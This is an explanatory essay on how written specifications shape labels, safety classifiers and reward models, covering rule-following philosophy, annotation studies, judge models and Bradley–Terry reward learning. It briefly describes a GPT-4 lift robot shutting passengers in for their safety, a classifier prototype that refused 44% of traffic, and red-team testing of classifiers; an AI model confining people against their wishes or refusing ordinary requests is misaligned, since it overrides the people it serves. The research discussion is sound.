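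Both arguments rely on the premise that people who write a rule foresee only some of the cases. This premise implies that some cases remain undecided only if the meaning of the words extends no further than the use people have already made of them. The best reply is that people can extend the meaning by decision. In a book on definition, the philosopher David Hitchcock gives the example of someone drafting a labour survey who has to settle which people without work count as "unemployed". Ordinary English doesn't settle this, but the drafter can, by writing what logic teachers call a precising definition.

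Similarly, the park authority could define a vehicle as anything with a motor and at least two wheels. The rule would then permit bicycles and roller skates but ban electric wheelchairs, as well as the memorial truck if it still has its engine. The definition settles all these cases, but it may settle some of them badly. None of these results is an error under the written rule. But if the authority wanted to keep out whatever endangers or annoys people in the park, it has replaced its target concept with a more convenient one.

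A stipulated definition also depends on the meanings of the words it uses. Skillful Reasoning's *Definitions and Conceptual Analysis*, a teaching text, suggests making "youth" precise by defining it as a developmentally average person under a certain age. The age limit is exact, but somebody still has to decide who is developmentally average.

### How a pupil continues a series

A glossary could define "developmentally average", but somebody would still have to apply the words in the definition. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who learns to add two repeatedly. He does it correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil may interpret that explanation differently too.

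Saul Kripke gave the problem an arithmetical form in 1982. Take someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define a function "quus", with the symbol ⊕, as follows:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus by "+" all along, rather than quus, in which case she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions. If she replies that she learned to count out two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The same aliasing now affects the words of the definition, which also have only a finite history of use.

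According to the argument against definitions, a text decides a case only when somebody applies its words to that case. Any instructions for applying the words consist of more words, so at some point a reader has to apply a word without help from the text. The text alone therefore never fixes the concept.

Wittgenstein held that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they go on to do. So he did not conclude that every application of a rule is as good as any other. Pupils with similar training do write 1002 after 1000 when adding two. On Kripke's reading, which many scholars dispute, this agreement within a community is the only basis we have for judging an application correct.

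The reply gives a team a practical goal, whatever its merits as philosophy. A definition is good enough if it ends in words that its readers apply in the same way, even if someone could conceivably misunderstand them. For example, readers are more likely to agree on whether "the recipient has asked the sender to stop" than on whether a message is "unwelcome". The team can test for agreement by giving several readers the same definition and the same cases. For a language model, this means testing its verdicts as well as its explanations, since a model may define a term correctly and then misapply it.

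### Annotators with and without guidelines

Annotators often disagree about how to label training data, and what their disagreement means depends on their instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view of, for example, whether a post is hateful, so the dataset is a detailed survey of their beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the one belief stated in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

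When annotators disagree in the descriptive case, they may simply hold different beliefs, and a researcher who takes the majority view discards that information. In the prescriptive case, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, so there is an error to fix. A platform that wants to enforce its own policy needs prescriptive labels. According to Röttger and colleagues, most datasets had been neither descriptive nor prescriptive, because their creators had not decided how to handle annotators' opinions.

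Their experiment used 200 Twitter posts and 60 annotators, randomly assigned to three groups of 20. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to say whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
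|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) corrects agreement for chance. If P is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e). The first row implies a P_e of about 0.67. Two annotators labelling at random, in the same proportions as the group, would therefore agree on about two-thirds of the posts, so the observed 73.9% is only about seven percentage points above chance.

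People who read a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who were simply asked for their opinions, and the two groups disagreed about much the same posts. The readers seem to have filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. Detailed guidelines mostly prevented this, at least for the 20 people and one batch of posts tested. The next section covers whether longer specifications also produce better classifiers.

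A κ of 0.78 means that readers largely agreed on how to apply the guidelines, but it does not show that the guidelines captured the intended concept. Guidelines also cannot settle every case. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, and they expect that guidelines will always have gaps that leave annotators to use personal judgement on some entries.

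*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually record only a label, not the guideline clause they relied on. When a label later looks wrong, the team can't tell whether the annotator misread a clause, picked the wrong one or found none that applied.

### Is the dog large, or does it break the rules?

Even after a team settles on a written definition, it has to choose what to ask its annotators. Suppose the definition says harassment is an insult or a threat. The team could ask whether a message breaks the rule against harassment. Or it could ask separately whether the message contains an insult and whether it contains a threat, then have a computer label the message as harassment if either answer is yes. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

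In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that written definitions don't fix a concept. They invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in a block of flats and guidelines for comments in an online forum. An object broke a code if it had any of three features. A dog, for example, was unsuitable if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each one under each experimental condition.

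In the factual condition, participants said which of the three features were present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a participant ticked at least one. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual condition "descriptive", but they don't mean what Röttger and colleagues mean by that word.)

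The factual condition produced more violations under all four codes. On average, the share of people who found a violation differed between the two conditions by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. It was significant for 63% of the meals whose factual labels already showed substantial disagreement.

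The "or" could be part of the explanation. If a meal has three doubtful features and a participant has an independent 20% chance of ticking each, the chance of at least one tick is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Someone who judges the meal as a whole may not let small doubts add up this way. But the "or" can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the normative condition were also less likely to mark 11 of the study's 12 features when judging them individually. People seem to set a higher threshold for calling a dog "large" if the label will get it banned.

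The researchers tested other explanations. Telling the factual group what the assessment was for, such as deciding whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space, did not remove the gap. In smaller checks, changing the order in which people judged the violation and the features made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation. The researchers hypothesize that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, can harm someone.

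Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either factual or normative labels and tested them all on normative labels. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and flagged too many violations. On average, training on factual labels reduced accuracy by about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For the forum comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one gained about 2 percentage points, while replacing factual labels with normative ones gained about 5.5.

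These gaps may not be the same size in ordinary traffic, because the researchers picked objects that arguably had at least one of the features. They also treat the normative labels as correct because the aim is to automate human judgement. A landlord who wanted to ban every large dog, without exception, could reasonably prefer the factual labels. Whichever labels are preferred, people applied the same list of three features to different sets of objects, depending on whether they thought their answers would have consequences. Annotators have to guess what follows from a positive verdict if the specification leaves it out.

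### Language models as readers of rules

Many developers now give their rules directly to a language model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which GPT-4 played a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. Under the same Laws, it later changed its interpretation of "harm" and let them out because longer confinement might do more harm than good.

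To measure how common such differences are, the researchers took 56 rules from the published principles that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude. Five open-weight models then judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed on more than 85%.

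Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departed from the usual answer in 13% of cases, all five would agree only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). But to miss unanimity in 85% of cases, each would have to depart from the usual answer nearly a third of the time, which is serious disagreement.

Lawyers have long dealt with statutes that reasonable people read differently, and He and colleagues borrowed two of their remedies. One is to give judges canons of construction, the conventions courts use to interpret a text, such as keeping closely to its wording or following its purpose. The researchers wrote 12 such instructions and tested them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Judges given none of them disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. The instructions helped more with some rules than others, and only a few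 helped at all with the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. Here a single judge model read each rule under all 12 instructions, in effect as 12 interpreters, and the researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of interpreters who return verdict y. For a yes-or-no verdict, D is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split evenly. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that lowered D. On 5,000 new conversations, the average for "must minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after "minimize overall threats" had become "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm". The other four rules in the experiment improved to a similar degree.

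The procedure rewards agreement, and interpreters can agree on something the rulemaker never wanted. The Athenians revised their definition to preserve a verdict they already shared, but this procedure has no such verdict. As safeguards, one version of the method penalised large changes to the wording, and seven people checked whether the new rules still meant the same. A majority found no substantial shift in the rules the researchers selected. He and colleagues acknowledge, however, that greater consistency does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

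One of their successes shows why. The original rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the revised rule prohibits replies that "promote or condone" them. Disagreement fell to a tenth of its former level. Under a literal reading, a recipe for onion soup violates the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it satisfies the revised one. The rule's author probably intended to allow such replies, but only the author could confirm that.

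## Do detailed written specifications improve safety classifiers?

A team can turn a written specification into a working detector in several ways. People can label examples according to the specification, and the team can train a classifier on those labels. A language model can write the training examples instead. Or a language model, called a judge model, can read the specification and apply it to each case as it arrives. Companies use all of these designs for safety classifiers, which screen users' requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers.

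### From the text to the classifier

OpenAI trained its earlier safety classifiers on labelled examples. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that staff collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a policy. The classifier never receives the policy as input and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. Such a classifier can be accurate, and it runs quickly and cheaply. But if the harassment team adds a clause about repeated pleas to its policy, annotators have to relabel the affected messages and engineers have to retrain the classifier.

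In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced the annotators with a language model. They wanted to stop chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their written specification, which they call a constitution, lists prohibited and permitted kinds of content. A model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests wrote queries for these categories, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out any refusals. The researchers added translations and paraphrases of the examples, along with ordinary requests, and fine-tuned one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs.

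When the policy changes, the team can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for real examples. But the finished classifier, like a traditional one, learns from examples rather than from the list, so it can still learn a superficial cue. If the generator writes every prohibited request in the same polished English, the classifier may treat polished English as a sign that a request is prohibited.

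A judge model takes a written policy as input along with the content to be classified, so a new sentence in the policy takes effect on the next message. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. This reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computation. For topics such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small classifiers first to find relevant content, and sends only that to its internal judge, Safety Reasoner.

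### Why permitted content needs stating

A classifier that learns from examples needs to see allowed content as well as prohibited content, even though a list of what is prohibited is logically enough to define what is allowed. Without allowed examples, the rule "mentions a chemical" may fit the training data just as well as "helps somebody make a chemical weapon".

The permitted list that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons includes school chemistry, cooking and water treatment, along with unrelated subjects such as gardening. It also includes counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals, which are harmful but outside this classifier's scope. Other entries include scaling up agricultural production, purifying natural gas and developing release systems for a computer program. Each repeats a phrase from the prohibited list, which covers purifying chemical agents, scaling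 up their production and designing systems to release them. The repetition is presumably meant to keep the classifier from predicting the label from a word like "purification" alone.

Their prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, which made it far too strict for real use. The researchers then greatly expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. After these changes, classifiers for the same weapons specification wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. A version for chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Because the researchers changed several things at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of the permitted list. They say that specifying permitted content is essential for limiting needless refusals, but admit they did not test all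 of their practical advice in controlled experiments.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, takes the idea further in a general-purpose filter for chatbot requests. Its specification fills 46 files and has 2,940 subcategories. Each prohibited subcategory has a permitted counterpart that shares its topic, uses similar vocabulary and differs only in intent. For example, the counterpart to requests for help with arson is requests about how fire investigators detect accelerants. Of the 1.26 million training prompts, 35% are prohibited, 48% are permitted but close to a boundary, and the rest are ordinary.

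An early version of HaloGuard shows why a classifier's permitted examples have to be complete. Its developers had translated only the prohibited prompts into other languages, so a non-Latin script was a sign of harm in the training data. The model flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Adding permitted prompts in every language reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On a multilingual test, the smaller released model still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a mostly European group. The developers attribute this to thin coverage of those languages in the training data.

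In English the model does much better. The usual measure is F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Across seven benchmarks the smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 90.9%, while the best competing model averages 87.0%. The larger one averages about 92%, though the report gives its false-alarm rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. These comparisons can't show how much the specification contributed. The competitors differ in their underlying models and their data, and HaloGuard's developers modelled the style of their synthetic prompts partly on the training portions of several of the same benchmarks.

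### What the verdict applies to

In the harassment team's example, an annotator missed a threat because the message arrived without its context. A specification has to define how much context is part of each case. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier judged a chatbot's answers without the questions, but some answers can't be interpreted that way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, in which one classifier judges the question and answer together. Its training data was still generated from a written specification.

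The classifier also has to judge unfinished answers, because the aim is to stop a harmful one midway. But the training labels apply only to complete exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, the shared opening appears once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless". Ordinary training then pushes the classifier towards a 0.5 probability of harm for that opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

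Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving each position t in the text a weight in training:

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_t′/τ)

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score, averaged over the last few tokens (words or parts of words), and a high score means "harmful". The sum runs over all positions t′, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. Positions with low scores get little weight, so the classifier can score the opening as harmless and raise its score later. But a high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight.

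They used this method to train a probe, a small classifier that runs on the chatbot's internal activations. In the finished system, the probe scores all traffic, and a fine-tuned language model rechecks the roughly 5.5% that looks suspicious. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the language model on everything.

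The researchers compare this 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than judging question and answer together. Raising the threshold also lowers the flag rate, so the figure means little without a measure of how much harmful content the classifier misses. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the new system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the older design.

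### How well judge models apply a policy

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with the general models it came from, with OpenAI's internal judge, and with gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. In the main test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its verdicts matched the reference labels under every policy. The other two tests used a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 and ToxicChat, a public collection of requests to a chatbot.

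| Model | Right on all policies | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column understate how accurately the models apply each policy. For example, a model that independently got each of ten policies right 92.6% of the time would get all ten right only 46% of the time (0.926¹⁰ ≈ 0.46). OpenAI does not say how many policies it used. The comparison between models is more informative. Given the same policies, the large version of gpt-oss-safeguard scores about 14 points higher than the general model it came from, so reading a policy and applying it well are partly separate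 skills.

OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It gives no figures for this, but some published results are consistent with it. HaloGuard's smaller model has a reported F1 of 83.5% on ToxicChat, a few points above the judge models in the table. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt for ToxicChat, while HaloGuard's developers had borrowed phrasing from the dataset's training portion.

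Sharma and colleagues more directly compared classifiers fine-tuned from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted in three ways, one of which included 32 examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked the most attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run. But the researchers had trained them on a large number of such attempts, and both models are now old.

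One likely reason for the advantage is that good labels contain information the policy leaves out. If experienced moderators consistently treat a certain joke as harmless, a classifier can learn this from their verdicts even though nobody wrote it down. It will also learn their bad habits. A judge model that has only the written policy has to guess about the joke. The remedy is to put more of what the moderators know into the specification, and a team at Cisco tested how much this can help.

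### Three hundred lines on harassment

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compares short and long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. For harassment, Cisco already had a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of rulings for human reviewers, and a prompt in its code. These contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team resolved the contradictions and merged the three texts into a specification of more than 300 lines.

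The new text classifies a conversation as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The text also includes rulings on boundary cases, worked examples with reasons, and guidance on how readily to flag a doubtful case.

It also calls for two verdicts on each conversation. "Intent" covers an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and "content" covers harmful material in the conversation. A user who asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the chatbot refuses. Someone who innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread may receive abusive content. A company investigating repeat offenders needs the intent verdict, while a company that only wants to keep abuse off the screen needs the content verdict. A single verdict would force both companies to use the same target concept.

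Berlin and Swanda first tested how changing the definition affects one model's labels. GPT-5.4 judged 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, under six definitions: four published by other organisations, Cisco's own one-paragraph definition and the full specification. The choice of definition hardly mattered for hate speech, where any two sets of labels differed on at most 20 conversations per thousand. For non-violent crime, which can include anything from piracy to drug manufacture, they differed on 209 to 587 per thousand. Cisco had derived its paragraph from the full specification, but the two gave noticeably different results on crime and harassment.

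Next, they had six different models judge real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset, once with Cisco's paragraph and once with the full text. The table shows how many times per thousand conversations each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about intent, first with the paragraph and then with the full text.

| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
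| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

The paper's headline 57-fold reduction in disagreement comes from GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment (22.9 divided by 0.4). The median reduction in this table is about 5.5-fold. Disagreement fell in every cell, but the smallest model, Nano, remained well behind on harassment. Nano flagged the conversation in 93% of its disagreements with Opus. It typically matched a harmful keyword and skipped the exclusion that followed, so a long specification only helps if the model can follow it.

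Human readers also had trouble. Four annotators labelled the HarmBench conversations using the full specification, and Berlin and Swanda compared three of the annotators with three models. The table gives the number of conversations per thousand on which each group of three disagreed about intent.

| Category | Three annotators | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
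| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Across 392 conversations, the difference is negligible for harassment (about 17 against 15). It is large for crime (about 118 against 33), but one rule may explain most of it. The specification counts piracy as a crime, and the paper mentions about 100 similar requests, such as how to download a film for free, that three of the four annotators did not flag. The annotators also tended to choose only the best-fitting category, although the instructions told them to decide on each one separately. Better training might have fixed both problems, but Berlin and Swanda point out that the specification changes often and retraining people each time is expensive.

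### Using disagreement to find gaps

The Cisco team treats disagreement between models as a sign that the specification is incomplete. It runs several models on real conversations and picks out the ones they disagree on. An AI system traces each disagreement to a section of the specification and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The models then judge the same conversations again, to check that the amendment worked and broke nothing else. Using models from different companies matters because closely related models may misread a passage in the same way.

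He et al. also used disagreement to improve rules, but they chose new wordings largely by how much each one reduced disagreement. In the Cisco procedure, a person makes the choice and can decide that both models are wrong.

Under the full specification, the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda checked a random selection of these disagreements by hand and found that in most of them, each model cited a different provision of the specification. For instance, one user quoted a slur from a song lyric and asked whether it was normal to hear it in music. The specification has rules about slurs, but it also excludes reports of hate speech. GPT-5.4 flagged the slur, while Opus treated the question as a report about the media, which is the reading Berlin and Swanda favor.

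In other cases, the classification depends on how suspicious the reader is. GPT-5.4 classified "how do people smoke meth?" as a request for help with drug use, while Opus classified it as a request for information. The specification has a setting for how cautiously to flag, but the models interpret "high" and "moderate" differently. Adding more clauses may not help much, since what is missing is an estimate of what people who ask such questions usually want.

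### Does agreement mean the labels are right?

Berlin and Swanda describe their labels as more accurate than those of human annotators, as well as more consistent. Their main figures measure consistency, and a narrower definition can improve that without making anyone's judgement better. Suppose two judges each flag a share a of all conversations, and a share s of each judge's flags coincide with the other's. They then disagree on a share

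D = 2a(1 − s)

of conversations. If each flags 2% and half their flags coincide, they disagree on 20 conversations per thousand. Now give them a narrower text, under which each flags 0.2% and still only half the flags coincide. They disagree on 2 per thousand. Disagreement has fallen to a tenth, but when one judge flags something, the other is no more likely to agree than before. Two judges who never flag anything agree perfectly.

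Cisco's full text seems narrower than its paragraph. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI. Under the full text, readers should flag harassment only when every required element is unambiguously present. Berlin and Swanda also warn that as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under that text.

The results also depend on how the conversations were weighted. For each category, the researchers sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's existing system suspected and 1,000 that it considered harmless, then weighted them to match real traffic. If the suspected group represents 0.88% of traffic, the rate given for harassment, each disagreement in that group adds only 0.044 per thousand to the result (8.8/200), while each disagreement in the harmless group adds 0.99. The 0.4 for GPT-5.4 Mini therefore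 implies roughly nine disagreements in the suspected group and none in the harmless group. The 22.9 measured with the paragraph must include at least 15 in the harmless group.

So the 57-fold reduction mostly reflects agreement about conversations that an earlier filter had already passed. That agreement is valuable to a company whose customers switch off filters that block too much, but it is weaker evidence about hard cases. If only about 16 of the sampled conversations were harassment, nine disagreements about suspected harassment would be a lot.

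Successive versions of the harassment specification provide more direct evidence about correctness. The first version, from February 2025, excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the conversations that annotators considered harmless, but it missed 65% of those they considered harassment, for an F1 of 0.47. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Several models could have agreed perfectly when applying that version and still missed all of them. Version 1.5 raised F1 to 0.65 but still missed 48%.

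Berlin and Swanda widened the written definition to match the annotators' judgement. But when they reviewed the 91 HarmBench verdicts on which most annotators disagreed with most models, they attributed the pattern to annotators who had not followed the definition. They therefore judged accuracy by the annotators in the first case and by the definition in the second.

The choice of standard also has a large effect on HaloGuard's results. Reviewers compared 1,420 of its apparent errors with its specification and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 731 of them. They reclassified 77% of the apparent misses, including a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", which the benchmark had labelled harmful. This cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Many of the rulings look sensible, but the corrected figure measures how well the model follows *HaloGuard 1.0*'s own rules. The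 reviewers also examined only cases where the model and benchmark disagreed. Cases that both got wrong still counted as successes, so the review could only improve the result.

Disagreement between capable models suggests a gap in a specification more strongly than agreement suggests that it is complete, because models from different companies learn from much of the same writing and may fill a gap with the same assumption. Outsiders can't check whether this happened at Cisco, because Berlin and Swanda have not published their specifications, which contain harmful examples that people could misuse. They also work for Cisco's AI security business, which has an interest in the method's success. The case for long specifications would be much stronger if an independent team wrote its own and compared the resulting labels with verdicts it had collected beforehand.

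### Rules that contain examples

Even companies that promote written policies combine them with examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends definitions, criteria for both violating and safe content, and four to six short labelled examples near the boundary between the two. It compares the result to a policy document combined with training examples. Cisco's team adds a permanent ruling to its specifications for every disagreement it investigates, much as courts build up case law around a statute.

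A worked example in a specification can convey more than a label in a training set because it includes a reason. For the rude birthday greeting, "no, because they are old friends and the insult is affectionate" shows which features mattered, which also helps with judging a rude message at a friend's retirement party. A conventional classifier can't use such a reason and receives only the label, so its builders have to convey the same point with many pairs of similar messages, as HaloGuard's developers did.

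Judge models also depend on examples during training. OpenAI first trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. It learned from these examples how to apply a policy, and can now apply policies it has not seen before.

A written specification of the concept's attributes is the better starting point for a safety classifier when the concept is new, changes often or has few recorded examples. The builders can read the specification and, when a verdict looks wrong, look for the clause responsible. Training on labeled examples is better when the concept is stable, tens of thousands of reliable verdicts exist, and the system has to be fast. Teams can also combine the methods by having a judge model use the specification to label data for a smaller classifier, which is one of the uses Berlin and Swanda intend for their labels. The smaller classifier then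 learns any mistakes in the specification, and may also learn to rely on cues the specification doesn't mention.

The best length for a specification is still unclear. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early tests suggest 400 to 600 works best because longer policies may confuse the model. Yet the 20-billion-parameter version agreed with Opus far more often when given Cisco's 300-line specification than when given its one-paragraph version. These findings may be compatible. Cisco's paragraph on harassment is about 60 words long, well below OpenAI's recommended range, and Berlin and Swanda tested nothing between the two lengths. They also did not remove the worked examples, boundary rulings or decision rules one at a time, so their results do not show whether the extra agreement came from the stated attributes or from the instances among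 them.

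## What does a reward model learn to measure?

A company that builds a safety classifier usually writes a policy first. Companies that build reward models have often started instead by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. The target concept, a good answer, is then whatever the raters have in mind when they choose.

### From choices to scores

A reward model has to turn these choices into a score for each single answer. The standard way is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things by paired comparison. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a rater chooses y₁ over y₂ is then

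P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Engineers fit the scores by minimising a loss, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out in *RewardBench 2*:

L = log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen)))

Suppose somebody asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A says seven minutes and explains how the time changes with the size of the egg. Answer B just says seven minutes. If the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, that a rater chooses A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B.

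Training then widens the gap between the two scores when a rater chooses A and narrows it when she chooses B. The size of each change is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other choice, which is 0.27 when she chooses A and 0.73 when she chooses B. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the changes cancel out (73 × 0.27 ≈ 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. In general, if the model is flexible enough, the gap settles at ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose A.

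### The missing reason

The label for this pair records only that the rater chose A. The rater may have done so because the explanation was useful, because A was longer, or because it sounded friendlier. If the more useful answers in the data are also the longer ones, usefulness and length are aliased, just as the two harassment rules were. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) makes this complaint about preference data in general, arguing that because the judgements are aggregates, it is hard to know which considerations the resulting reward will favour.

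Pooling the raters can also make firm disagreement look like a weak preference. Suppose that 60% of them always want the explanation and 40% always want the bare number. The gap settles at ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, the same value as if every rater had a weak and wavering preference for explanations. In the terms of Röttger and colleagues, the data are descriptive, a survey of opinion, but training treats them as if they stated one standard.

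A team can reduce this by giving its raters detailed guidelines. The reward model still receives only the raters' choices, so the guidelines can affect what it learns only by changing those choices.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Even unlimited comparisons would not fully settle what a reward model learns to measure. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain ambiguous even with infinite data and raters who behave exactly as the model assumes. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several different reward functions would have produced the same data.

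The Bradley–Terry formula predicts choices from the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to the egg question doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons within each prompt therefore can't show whether the best answer about eggs is better than the worst answer about tax. This doesn't matter when choosing among answers to one prompt, but it does when an engineer wants to discard every answer in a large dataset that scores below some fixed number.

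Raters who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about the true scores than raters who never do. Perfect raters make the same choices among three answers whether the true scores are 2, 1 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, because only the order affects their choices. Under Bradley–Terry, raters choose the first answer over the second 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second, so we can infer the size of the gap from how often they choose each answer. Skalse and colleagues say that noisy comparisons of this kind contain cardinal information, while noiseless ones contain only ordinal information. The sizes of the gaps matter whenever outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of getting the best or the worst answer has the same average score as the middle answer in the first case (1 against 1), but a much higher one in the second (5 against 1).

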